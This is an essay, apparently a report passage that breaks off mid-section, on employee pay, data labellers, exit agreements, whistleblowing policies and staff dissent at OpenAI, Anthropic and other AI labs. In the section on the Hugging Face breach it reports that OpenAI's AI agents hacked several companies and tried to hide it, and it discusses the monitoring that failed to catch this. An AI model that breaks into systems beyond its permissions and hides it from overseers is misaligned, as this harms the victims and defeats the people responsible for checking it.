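*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme for donating their shares to charity. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer staff pledge. TechCrunch estimated the pledges at about $23 billion and the matching shares at roughly $53 billion when the stock traded at $95. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) notes that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

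Few employers have asked staff to give so much, and the scheme is some evidence that many employees are sincere. This sacrifice differs from low pay because employees receive the wealth first and can choose which causes to support. Weinberg points out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that other shareholders bear part of the cost of the match.

The scheme may not make employees freer to speak. Suppose an engineer owns shares worth $1 million and pledges half of them with a three-for-one match. She keeps $500,000, and charities will receive $2 million. If she reveals a fault and the price falls by 20%, she loses $100,000 and the charities lose $400,000. Pledging has halved her personal loss, but if she gives to malaria prevention, she also has an unselfish reason to stay silent. Nobody has tested whether participants think this way.

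The founders have gained far more. Amodei received $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*), and by December 2026 his fortune exceeded $25 billion. He and the other six founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, though the prospectus describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. At OpenAI, Altman had no equity and a salary of $76,000. Staff at both companies share in the gains, so it would be hard to argue that their leaders are getting rich by underpaying people devoted to the mission.

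### The Kenyan workers who helped filter ChatGPT

Labs also depend on workers who have no shares and are not their employees. To stop a model from producing descriptions of violence or sexual abuse, developers can train a separate filter to recognise them. The filter learns from examples labelled by people, who have to read a great deal of this material.

In late 2021 OpenAI gave this work to Sama, an outsourcing company with workers in Nairobi. Billy Perrigo (2023) reported in TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic* that three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, covered sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. The labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52.

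About three dozen people did the work. Some told TIME they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. One worker had recurring visions after reading a graphic account of sexual abuse committed in front of a child. All four workers whom Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally and that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful.

Sama disputed much of this. It said that workers had to label 70 passages per shift, could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax and could see counsellors individually or in groups. It said the $12.50 also paid for premises, team leaders and quality checks. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support, and that it had understood workers could refuse material without penalty.

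Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate project in which it collected disturbing images for OpenAI, some of them illegal in the United States. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication. Sama said its own staff had not vetted the request properly, and that OpenAI had sent instructions covering illegal categories only after work had started. Most of the labellers moved to other projects and lost a monthly bonus for handling explicit content, and some lost their jobs.

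### Labelling since 2025

Labs now pay for a much wider range of human judgement. Mercor, a company that recruits contractors for AI labs, said in 2025 that it paid an average of more than $85 an hour, largely because models had become good enough that correcting them required doctors, lawyers and programmers. Workers with less specialised skills have done less well.

GlobalLogic, a contractor, employed thousands of people to rate and correct the answers of Google's AI products. The Guardian and WIRED reported in September 2025 that some raters encountered violent and sexual material they had not expected. WIRED also found that raters hired directly by GlobalLogic earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through other agencies earned $18 to $22 for the same work. This pay gap is closer to exploitation than anything in the pay of lab employees, because the raters do the same job and an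 intermediary or its client gains from the difference.

More than 200 of these raters lost their jobs that summer during a dispute over pay and conditions. Two filed complaints with the US labour relations board, alleging that GlobalLogic had dismissed them unfairly, one for raising concerns about pay transparency. Google replied that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, not for Alphabet. OpenAI had made much the same point about Sama. A worker with a complaint can find that neither the company that chooses the work nor the one that sets the pay accepts responsibility.

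In January 2025, contractors for the American labelling company Scale AI sued it in California, alleging that it had made them work with prompts about violence, suicide and child abuse without adequately protecting their mental health. Scale denied wrongdoing and said that it warned people about sensitive material, let them opt out and offered wellbeing support.

More than 150 people who had worked on AI systems and social media moderation also voted in Nairobi in May 2023 to form a union, and moderators' unions from several countries founded a global alliance there in April 2025. Kenyan labellers have their own association. But a strike by labellers is less effective than one by resident doctors, because a labelling company can move a project to another country far more easily than a hospital can move its patients.

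### Who pays for the safety work

When TIME asked about the Kenyan contracts, OpenAI invoked its mission and called classifying harmful material a necessary step. That explanation to a journalist doesn't show that anyone gave the labellers the same reason for their work. *AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023) found that labelling companies commonly hid their clients behind code names, so workers did not know whose system they were training.

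Unlike the believer in Besley and Ghatak's model, labellers who don't know what the project is can't make up for low pay with satisfaction in its success. The mission therefore can't explain their low pay. They accepted it because they had few better offers, as people do in many badly paid jobs.

AI systems may take over some of the work of reviewing harmful material. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) described how to train a model to be harmless by having an AI system, instead of people, judge which answers were harmful. This can spare many people from reading the worst material, but it also removes paid work, and labs still need people to check the AI's judgements.

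Better terms would have cost OpenAI very little. Its three contracts with Sama came to about $200,000, less than a seventh of the stock it awarded to an average employee in 2025. Paying Sama more would not have been enough, because Sama decided how much of the money reached the labellers. OpenAI would also have had to write a minimum wage and a limit on daily exposure into the contracts, and check that Sama kept to them.

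## What AI lab contracts and speaking-up policies say

OpenAI let an outsourcing company set the Kenyan labellers' terms, but it wrote detailed rules about what its own employees could say after leaving. Journalists obtained those rules in May 2024. OpenAI withdrew the harshest ones within days, and Anthropic soon had to explain its own contracts too.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) described the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. Its non-disparagement clause forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. They also had to keep the agreement secret, so even admitting that it existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

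Vested shares are normally safe from this kind of threat. If an engineer with 4,000 vested shares worth $100 each revealed a fault and the share price fell 20%, she would normally lose $80,000. Under OpenAI's terms she could have lost all $400,000. Waiting would not have removed the risk, because the promise never expired.

Vox followed five days later with the documents themselves. A separation letter told departing employees to sign a release of claims (a promise not to sue) within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity. In two cases, though, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative insisted on the deadline. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing could affect her equity and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening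 to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead warned that he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales in which a private company's staff can turn shares into cash. That could have left him with shares worth millions of dollars that he could not sell. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it did not expect this to change. But the founding documents of the company that held the equity gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell. They also let it reduce a dismissed employee's vested holding to nothing.

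Most departing employees who came under this pressure signed, but Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, did not. He explained in a statement quoted in *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* that he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly. He said that leaving without signing meant giving up what would probably have become a huge sum.

OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. If so, Kokotajlo could have kept his shares, but he couldn't have known that when he refused to sign. His decision is therefore good evidence that concern about the mission can outweigh a great deal of money. But he is one person, and many of the colleagues who signed may have cared about safety as much as he did.

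### The apology and the release

Altman apologised the day after the first story, writing that he had not known about the provision and should have. Jason Kwon, then the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox pointed out that Kwon had signed a separation letter containing the threat, and that Altman had signed the equity company's founding documents in April 2023.

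A chief executive can sign long legal documents without reading them closely, so the signatures don't prove what Altman knew. Some former employees did not believe him. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025, twelve of them asked to support Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, accusing the company of betraying the mission that had attracted them. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to staff about the agreements.

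OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the old ones, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

Few people confirmed their release at first. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from soon afterwards, put the number of former employees who had been unable to criticise the company in the hundreds. The title refers to how some companies get around the secrecy of warrants. They state on their websites that they have never had to reveal client data, and delete the statement if that changes. A former employee can likewise announce that she is free to criticise OpenAI, and readers may then wonder whether those who make no such announcement are still bound.

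The secret clause makes it much harder to measure how much the safety mission itself kept former employees quiet. A researcher who left OpenAI in 2022 and said nothing may have believed that criticism would help a careless rival, but she may also have signed an agreement that forbade her to criticize the company or to say why she couldn't.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

The exit papers were mainly a threat to people who criticised OpenAI in public. In July 2024 a separate dispute emerged over whether the company's contracts also stopped staff from talking to the government.

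One or more anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment and has a rule against contracts that obstruct reports to it. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four allegations about OpenAI's agreements:

- They banned disparagement without exempting reports of securities violations to the SEC.
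- They required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- They required employees to keep the agreements secret, although the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- They made employees give up the financial rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, asked the SEC to fine the company even if it had since corrected its contracts. He also argued that "You cannot build safe AGI in the dark," appealing to OpenAI's own purpose.

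On 1 August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman asking how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted each request. Many refusals would have been damning, but no requests would have been harder to interpret, because employees may not ask at all if they need their employer's permission to report it.

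### The Right to Warn letter

Between the apology and the complaint, thirteen current and former AI lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 4 June 2024. Eleven were from OpenAI, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The OpenAI signatories included Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, who had all left the company. Six people signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

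The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested financial benefits.
2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise risks with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let employees raise risks publicly as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
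4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

They accepted that employees should try an anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. They argued that until then, employees should stay free to take their concerns to the public, because ordinary whistleblower protection mostly covers illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

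The most contentious of these demands concerns publishing confidential information. An employee could sincerely believe in a danger that doesn't exist and still reveal something valuable to a rival, which under the race argument would itself harm safety. The signatories tried to limit the damage by requiring that other routes fail first, but they did not say who would decide whether they had.

Casey Newton was more sceptical in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. He noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in an accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Newton allowed that confidentiality agreements might explain why the signatories offered so little detail. Outsiders can't tell whether a critic has no specific accusations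 or isn't allowed to make them. Such agreements therefore hurt even an honest company, which can't cite the lack of specific accusations as proof that it has nothing to hide.

The letter fits the prediction that people who believe in a safety mission will use that mission to object. The signatories began by affirming AI's potential benefits, then cited the labs' own warnings about its dangers and asked the labs to act on them.

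### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's contracts

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. In mid-2024 a writer on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety, claimed that the company had offered at least one employee a substantial sum to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had routinely put such clauses in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity.

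Anthropic and OpenAI both had terms that gave people a financial reason to stay silent. Someone who turned down Anthropic's severance terms gave up money she had not yet received, while someone who turned down OpenAI's terms risked losing what she had already earned.

McCandlish did not deny that some agreements had been confidential. He said that everyone who had signed one could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns but would still honour mutual agreements. He said that routine use of the clauses conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June.

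By that date OpenAI's exit papers had been in the news for two weeks. Anthropic may have acted because of its mission, because it had seen what happened to OpenAI, or both. It announced the change only after a public accusation. But the mission did give its leaders a reason to drop the clauses, and they could hardly dispute that reason.

Google DeepMind's best-known restriction is its non-compete clause. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that these clauses kept some DeepMind staff in Britain from joining a rival for up to a year, and that the company paid some of them while they waited. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

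A DeepMind researcher with a non-compete can still criticise the company, but she can't quickly move to a lab that she thinks is more careful. A year's wait matters because the field changes so quickly. Her threat to resign is therefore less effective, which in Hirschman's account also weakens her complaints. But the clause is weak evidence of how DeepMind sees its mission, because its British contracts may differ from those of OpenAI and Anthropic for legal reasons. California, where both have their headquarters, does not enforce most non-competes.

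### How OpenAI's policy works

OpenAI first published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and issued a much fuller one on 12 January 2026. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, had sent OpenAI a critique of the older version. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new policy the most comprehensive of any frontier lab.

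OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, agents, outside workers and anyone else who provides services to the company. This wording could cover data labellers. But unless the problem involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency, OpenAI asks outside workers to go to their own employer first, so a labeller would have to raise a complaint about her employer with that employer before going to OpenAI.

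The definition leaves out former employees, except where European Union (EU) law requires the company to include them. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, OpenAI said in late 2025 that former employees could use some of its reporting channels. OpenAI did not list them among the people its policy protected from retaliation.

Staff can report two kinds of problem. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, and it includes intentional breaches of OpenAI's AI safety policies. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. An employee needs only a reasonable belief, not proof. OpenAI handles the two kinds of report very differently:

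| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to take it | A manager, HR, the legal or compliance team, or an anonymous Integrity Line | Ordinary discussion at work, or the compliance team or Integrity Line |
| What OpenAI does | Gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a rule | Checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| Timing | Aims to acknowledge it in two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days | Promises to say when the review is over, but sets no deadline |
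| Who may hear of it | The board's Audit Committee, if it is serious | Senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee |

OpenAI promises to investigate misconduct, such as a team deliberately skipping a test that company rules require. If an engineer instead thinks the required test is too easy to pass, she has a safety concern. The compliance team can consult experts, conclude that the appropriate people made the decision, and close the matter. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation.

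Making sure that the decision-makers have heard the engineer is a sensible minimum, because compliance officers can't settle a technical dispute about a model and she may be wrong. But it does little good when the decision-makers are the problem. At the Countess of Chester Hospital, the right executives knew of the consultants' suspicions for a year before anyone called the police.

An employee who uses the Integrity Line can stay anonymous while exchanging messages with the compliance team, and OpenAI states that it cannot see the data that would identify her. But OpenAI can still read what she writes, which could help identify her. If only four people saw a test result, a report about it narrows the possible senders to those four.

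OpenAI strongly encourages staff to report inside the company, but it also allows them to go to regulators, the police or Congress without telling it first. It does not give them the same permission to go to journalists or campaign groups, and it lists leaks to the media as misconduct that colleagues should report. The policy's rules are looser in the EU, so staff there may have a protected way to go to the press that their US colleagues lack. EU law can protect public disclosure if, for example, the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent.

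OpenAI's definition of retaliation covers a pattern of isolating someone as well as demotion and dismissal, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who wanted to punish a critic would probably do it through a poor performance review, so the critic's protection depends on who decides whether the review was honest. A critic also has reason to be careful about complaining internally. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites SEC figures showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their company, compared with 95% of those who suffered retaliation. The difference may be partly because an employer can't punish someone it doesn't know about.

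OpenAI now meets much of what the Right to Warn signatories asked for on criticism and equity. It has an anonymous channel through which reports can reach the board, but the company runs the channel and its policy names no independent expert body. The largest gap is that, outside the EU, the policy does not protect someone who publishes confidential information about a danger after every other way of raising it has failed.

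In its policy, OpenAI calls raising safety concerns a core part of its mission and tells staff to come forward if a decision threatens the company's ability to carry out that mission. Just before that, it asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, disagreement alone "does not mean something has gone wrong". This is fair advice about ordinary disputes, but staff who believe they are protecting humanity may conclude too easily that everyone meant well.

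### What the other labs publish

Outsiders can read much less about the other labs' rules. The first column below combines AIWI's findings from December 2025 with OpenAI's later revision. The other two columns show what companies told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025.

| Company | Can outsiders read the policy? | Does it cover dangers that break no rule? | Do contracts limit public disclosure of risks? |
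|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, through confidentiality terms and some mutual non-disparagement agreements |
| Anthropic | Only the part about its main safety policy | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | Only Google's general code of conduct | Yes | Yes, but not reports made internally or to regulators |
| xAI | No | No | No answer |
| Meta | Fragments at most | No answer | No answer |

Anthropic published its speaking-up policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, and leaves other misconduct to policies that were not public at the time. Employees can report anonymously through an outside company's system. Reports go to the executive in charge of the scaling policy or, if they concern that executive, to Anthropic's president. Both are co-founders, so an employee who doubts the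 founders' judgement must first report to one of them.

The narrow scope also gives Anthropic some control over what counts as a breach. Whenever it removes a commitment from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it updated in February 2026, staff can no longer use this channel to report that the commitment was broken. Staff can also use an emergency alert system for harmful uses of Anthropic's products and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, according to a company page updated in July 2026. AIWI praised Anthropic for promising to monitor how well the reporting policy works, which no other frontier lab had publicly done.

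Google DeepMind described the most generous rules in the survey. It said it would acknowledge a report within seven days and reach an outcome within 90, and that employees could go to regulators if it missed its deadlines. These promises would be better than OpenAI's, but outsiders can't check them against DeepMind's internal policies.

The survey asked whether companies protected disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and campaign groups. OpenAI chose the answer that indicated full protection, but its accompanying note mentioned only government agencies. Someone who read only the answer would think that OpenAI protected staff who went to the press.

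xAI keeps its policy private. Asked why in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it replied that the policy applied only to its own employees. That is true of most such policies, and a researcher choosing between two job offers might still want to compare them. By its own account, xAI covers only violations of the law and protects outside disclosure only to a regulator. An engineer there who feared that a legal model was dangerous would get no help from the policy.

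Meta published at most fragments of its speaking-up policy. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, answered when Transformer asked whether they would publish more. AIWI argues on its campaign page that such policies contain no trade secrets worth protecting and that companies such as ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment, already publish theirs. One AI company, which AIWI has not named, sent it a legal demand to stop the campaign.

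### Whether safety-minded labs were stricter

Technology companies commonly restrict what former staff can say, whatever the company's mission. When Sarah Wynn-Williams published a critical book about her time at Facebook, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting it. So restrictive terms at a lab with a safety mission don't, on their own, show anything about the mission.

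The harshest known terms belonged to OpenAI, a lab with a safety mission. But Anthropic, which emphasizes safety at least as much, used milder ones, and five companies are too few to reveal a pattern. xAI and Meta may also have strict terms that nobody has leaked. OpenAI's threat to take back equity dates from 2019, the year it created a for-profit subsidiary, and a nonprofit has no shares to take back. In the emails that Vox quoted, company representatives appealed to deadlines and standard practice and did not ask anyone to keep quiet for humanity's sake.

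There is better evidence that the mission helped to change the terms. Kokotajlo refused to sign because he feared that OpenAI would handle AGI irresponsibly. A source close to the company complained to Vox that documents meant to put "safe and beneficial AGI" first had created several ways to punish critics. McCandlish said that Anthropic dropped its own clauses because of its mission. Meta's staff would have found it harder to accuse their employer of hypocrisy.

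Yet OpenAI kept the provision for five years while employing many people who believed in its mission, and dropped it within days of the first news story. Secrecy partly explains the delay, since many current employees did not know about the terms. People could also be angry without caring about safety, because a threat to vested shares alarms anyone who owns them. The mission seems to have motivated a few people to resist, and publicity gave the company a reason to drop the provision.

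The newer policies are harder to explain as responses to scandal. AIWI notes that Anthropic published its document without pressure from a regulator or a public row, and OpenAI published its fuller policy 25 days later. AIWI had been lobbying both companies, and a Californian law with protections for AI whistleblowers had just come into force, so competition may not be the only reason for what looks like the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing such protections, which they argued could expose trade secrets, though Anthropic eventually supported the Californian law. Unlike a law, a company's own policy lets the company choose which disclosures to protect and change its mind later.

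## Dissent, resignations and dismissals at AI labs from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against staff who raise safety concerns in good faith, but employees can judge that promise only by how the company treats its critics. Since 2023, researchers have clashed publicly with OpenAI and Anthropic over safety several times. At least some had already complained inside the company, and some, but not all, lost their jobs or shares. At least one side appealed to the mission in most of these disputes, and both sides did in the largest.

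### The staff letter of November 2023

The largest act of dissent at an AI lab was a demand by OpenAI employees that the board reinstate their chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. This nonprofit board controlled the company at the time, and its duty was to the mission rather than to investors. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He returned less than a week after his dismissal.

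The staff accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". They complained that the board had given no written evidence against Altman and had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That position is easier to defend than it sounds, because OpenAI had promised in its Charter to stop competing if a safer project came close to AGI first. But employees could lose their jobs, teams and shares if the directors acted on it.

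Staff risked little by signing, since Microsoft had offered to hire them. Refusing was riskier because OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and that sale would probably have collapsed along with the company. Some employees later told Business Insider that colleagues had pressed them to sign and that they did not want to work for Microsoft.

People still disagree about whether Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023 had anything to do with safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that many employees were afraid to oppose him. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board blamed a breakdown in trust and concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal.

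The letter shows that well-paid lab staff will defy their leaders. It is much weaker evidence of the mission's effect, because loyalty to Altman, money and fear of losing the company also gave staff reasons to sign. Three board members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024), so staff who accused the board of neglecting the mission helped to remove the directors most concerned with safety.

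### Jan Leike and the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, so he had evidently raised his objections internally before he left. He also said that OpenAI carried a responsibility on behalf of all humanity.

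OpenAI's leaders did not contest his main point. Altman wrote that "he's right we have a lot more to do". In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims* (2024), Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, added that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that OpenAI would continue its safety research. They did not address the complaint about computing power, which was the most awkward for them because it concerned a specific promise.

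OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team, then set up a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its own directors. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI announced the committee along with the start of training for its next frontier model. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks to do similar work, so resigning did little harm to his career. Having another lab with a safety mission to join also made it easier for him to criticise OpenAI.

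### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

A month earlier, OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of Leike's team, and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, but Silicon UK noted that it was unclear what the two were accused of leaking.

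Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) summarises Aschenbrenner's own account of his dismissal, which he gave in a podcast interview. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its models and research secrets from spies, particularly Chinese ones. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with the board. Human resources gave him a formal warning for sharing it and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist. Before dismissing him, the company questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty.

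He says the leak was a brainstorming document he had sent to outside researchers six months earlier, and that the company told him it would only have warned him for this if he had not also written the security memo. OpenAI told the New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure, and disputed his description of its security.

He may have broken a rule and also received a harsher punishment because he had embarrassed managers in front of the board. If so, OpenAI could point to a real breach even though it would not have dismissed him without the memo. The best test would be whether it dismissed other employees who shared similar documents and had never complained, but only OpenAI has those records.

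Aschenbrenner said he turned down equity worth nearly $1 million because he would not sign the exit agreement. He later founded an investment fund focused on AI, so the dismissal did not ruin him, but he could not have known that when he sent the memo.

### Leaving in order to be believed

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for AGI, left on good terms in October 2024 and listed Altman among the people who had commented on drafts of his farewell post. But he wrote that the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish, according to Fortune (2024). He also hoped his warnings would be more effective from outside the industry, because people often dismiss warnings from within it "as hype".

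His reasoning complicates Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (speaking up), because an employee may expect outsiders to believe her only after she has given up her salary. This is more likely at a lab that warns of catastrophe while selling shares, since warnings from its current staff can look like advertising. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, also described a "chilling effect" on research about AGI's risks and said the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over publications. Both men described limits on what staff could publish, which may exist even where people argue freely in meetings.

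Former staff can also cite the mission in appeals to officials with power over the company. In April 2025, according to Fortune, a group that included Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson signed an open letter asking state attorneys general to stop OpenAI from removing the nonprofit's control. The following month, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control and said it had consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The officials' legal authority over the nonprofit probably mattered more than the former employees' argument from the mission.

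### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, hacked into several companies and tried to hide it. The most serious attack was on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. The New York Times reported this exchange, and a letter from members of Congress cited the report, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

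The warning appears to have been right. OpenAI later ran new monitoring tools on a replay of the Hugging Face attack, and they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. Tools from the spring might have done worse, since it is easier to build a monitor for an attack that has already happened. Even so, this is the best evidence from an AI lab that listening to a particular employee might have prevented harm.

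These employees spoke up, and the reported account does not mention retaliation. Their managers decided that the schedule mattered more. In their reported answer, the managers did not appeal to the good of humanity or the danger of a careless rival, and managers at a software company with no safety mission might have given the same answer.

After the breach, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for slower development of the most advanced AI. Staff may have helped persuade Amodei and Altman to back a slower pace that September, but the hacks and the political reaction to them gave executives other reasons to change course.

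### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he announced that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the competitive pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. He thought researchers can see the dangers but carry on because they accept the race argument. He also argued that private companies should not decide by themselves whether to build such systems.

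The Anthropic whistleblower told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that employees had to stay six months before any of their shares vested, and that he left after four. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". If he had kept quiet for another two months, his first shares would have vested shortly before Anthropic went public. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had also criticised, so his warning could have cost him money there too. But those shares may have made it easier for him to leave without another job.

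Coxon was closer to a dissenter than a whistleblower, the term used in Mills's headline. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about the future because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His resignation is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had broken a promise, and better evidence that someone can object to a lab's whole strategy without having caught anyone doing wrong. An internal reporting channel would not have helped him much, since no investigator can correct a strategy that the company's leaders openly defend. Press accounts do not establish whether he had argued his case to managers first.

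Coxon also said that there "sometimes" seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. This is rare insider testimony about the race argument, and it suggests that fear of rivals makes a fast pace seem acceptable at a lab that is unusually worried about safety. He did not say that anyone had used the argument to silence him.

Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that two current employees had backed Coxon.

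Nobody has reported that Anthropic punished Hubinger. That is to its credit, because few companies would let the person responsible for a problem announce that they have no plan to solve it. However, Hubinger is senior and hard to replace, he defended his colleagues' intentions alongside his criticism, and Anthropic's leaders had themselves warned of extinction. Anthropic's response to a junior employee who accused a named executive of skipping a test would be better evidence of how much dissent it tolerates.

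Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace appeared within days. He may or may not have meant it as a reply to Coxon, but he accepted much of Coxon's diagnosis while keeping Anthropic in the race. Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. None of this reversed the decision to keep building, which Coxon objected to most.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

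On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. He was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. METR was investigating the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation, and Balesni had worked on the same investigation. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and had coined the term "pacing".

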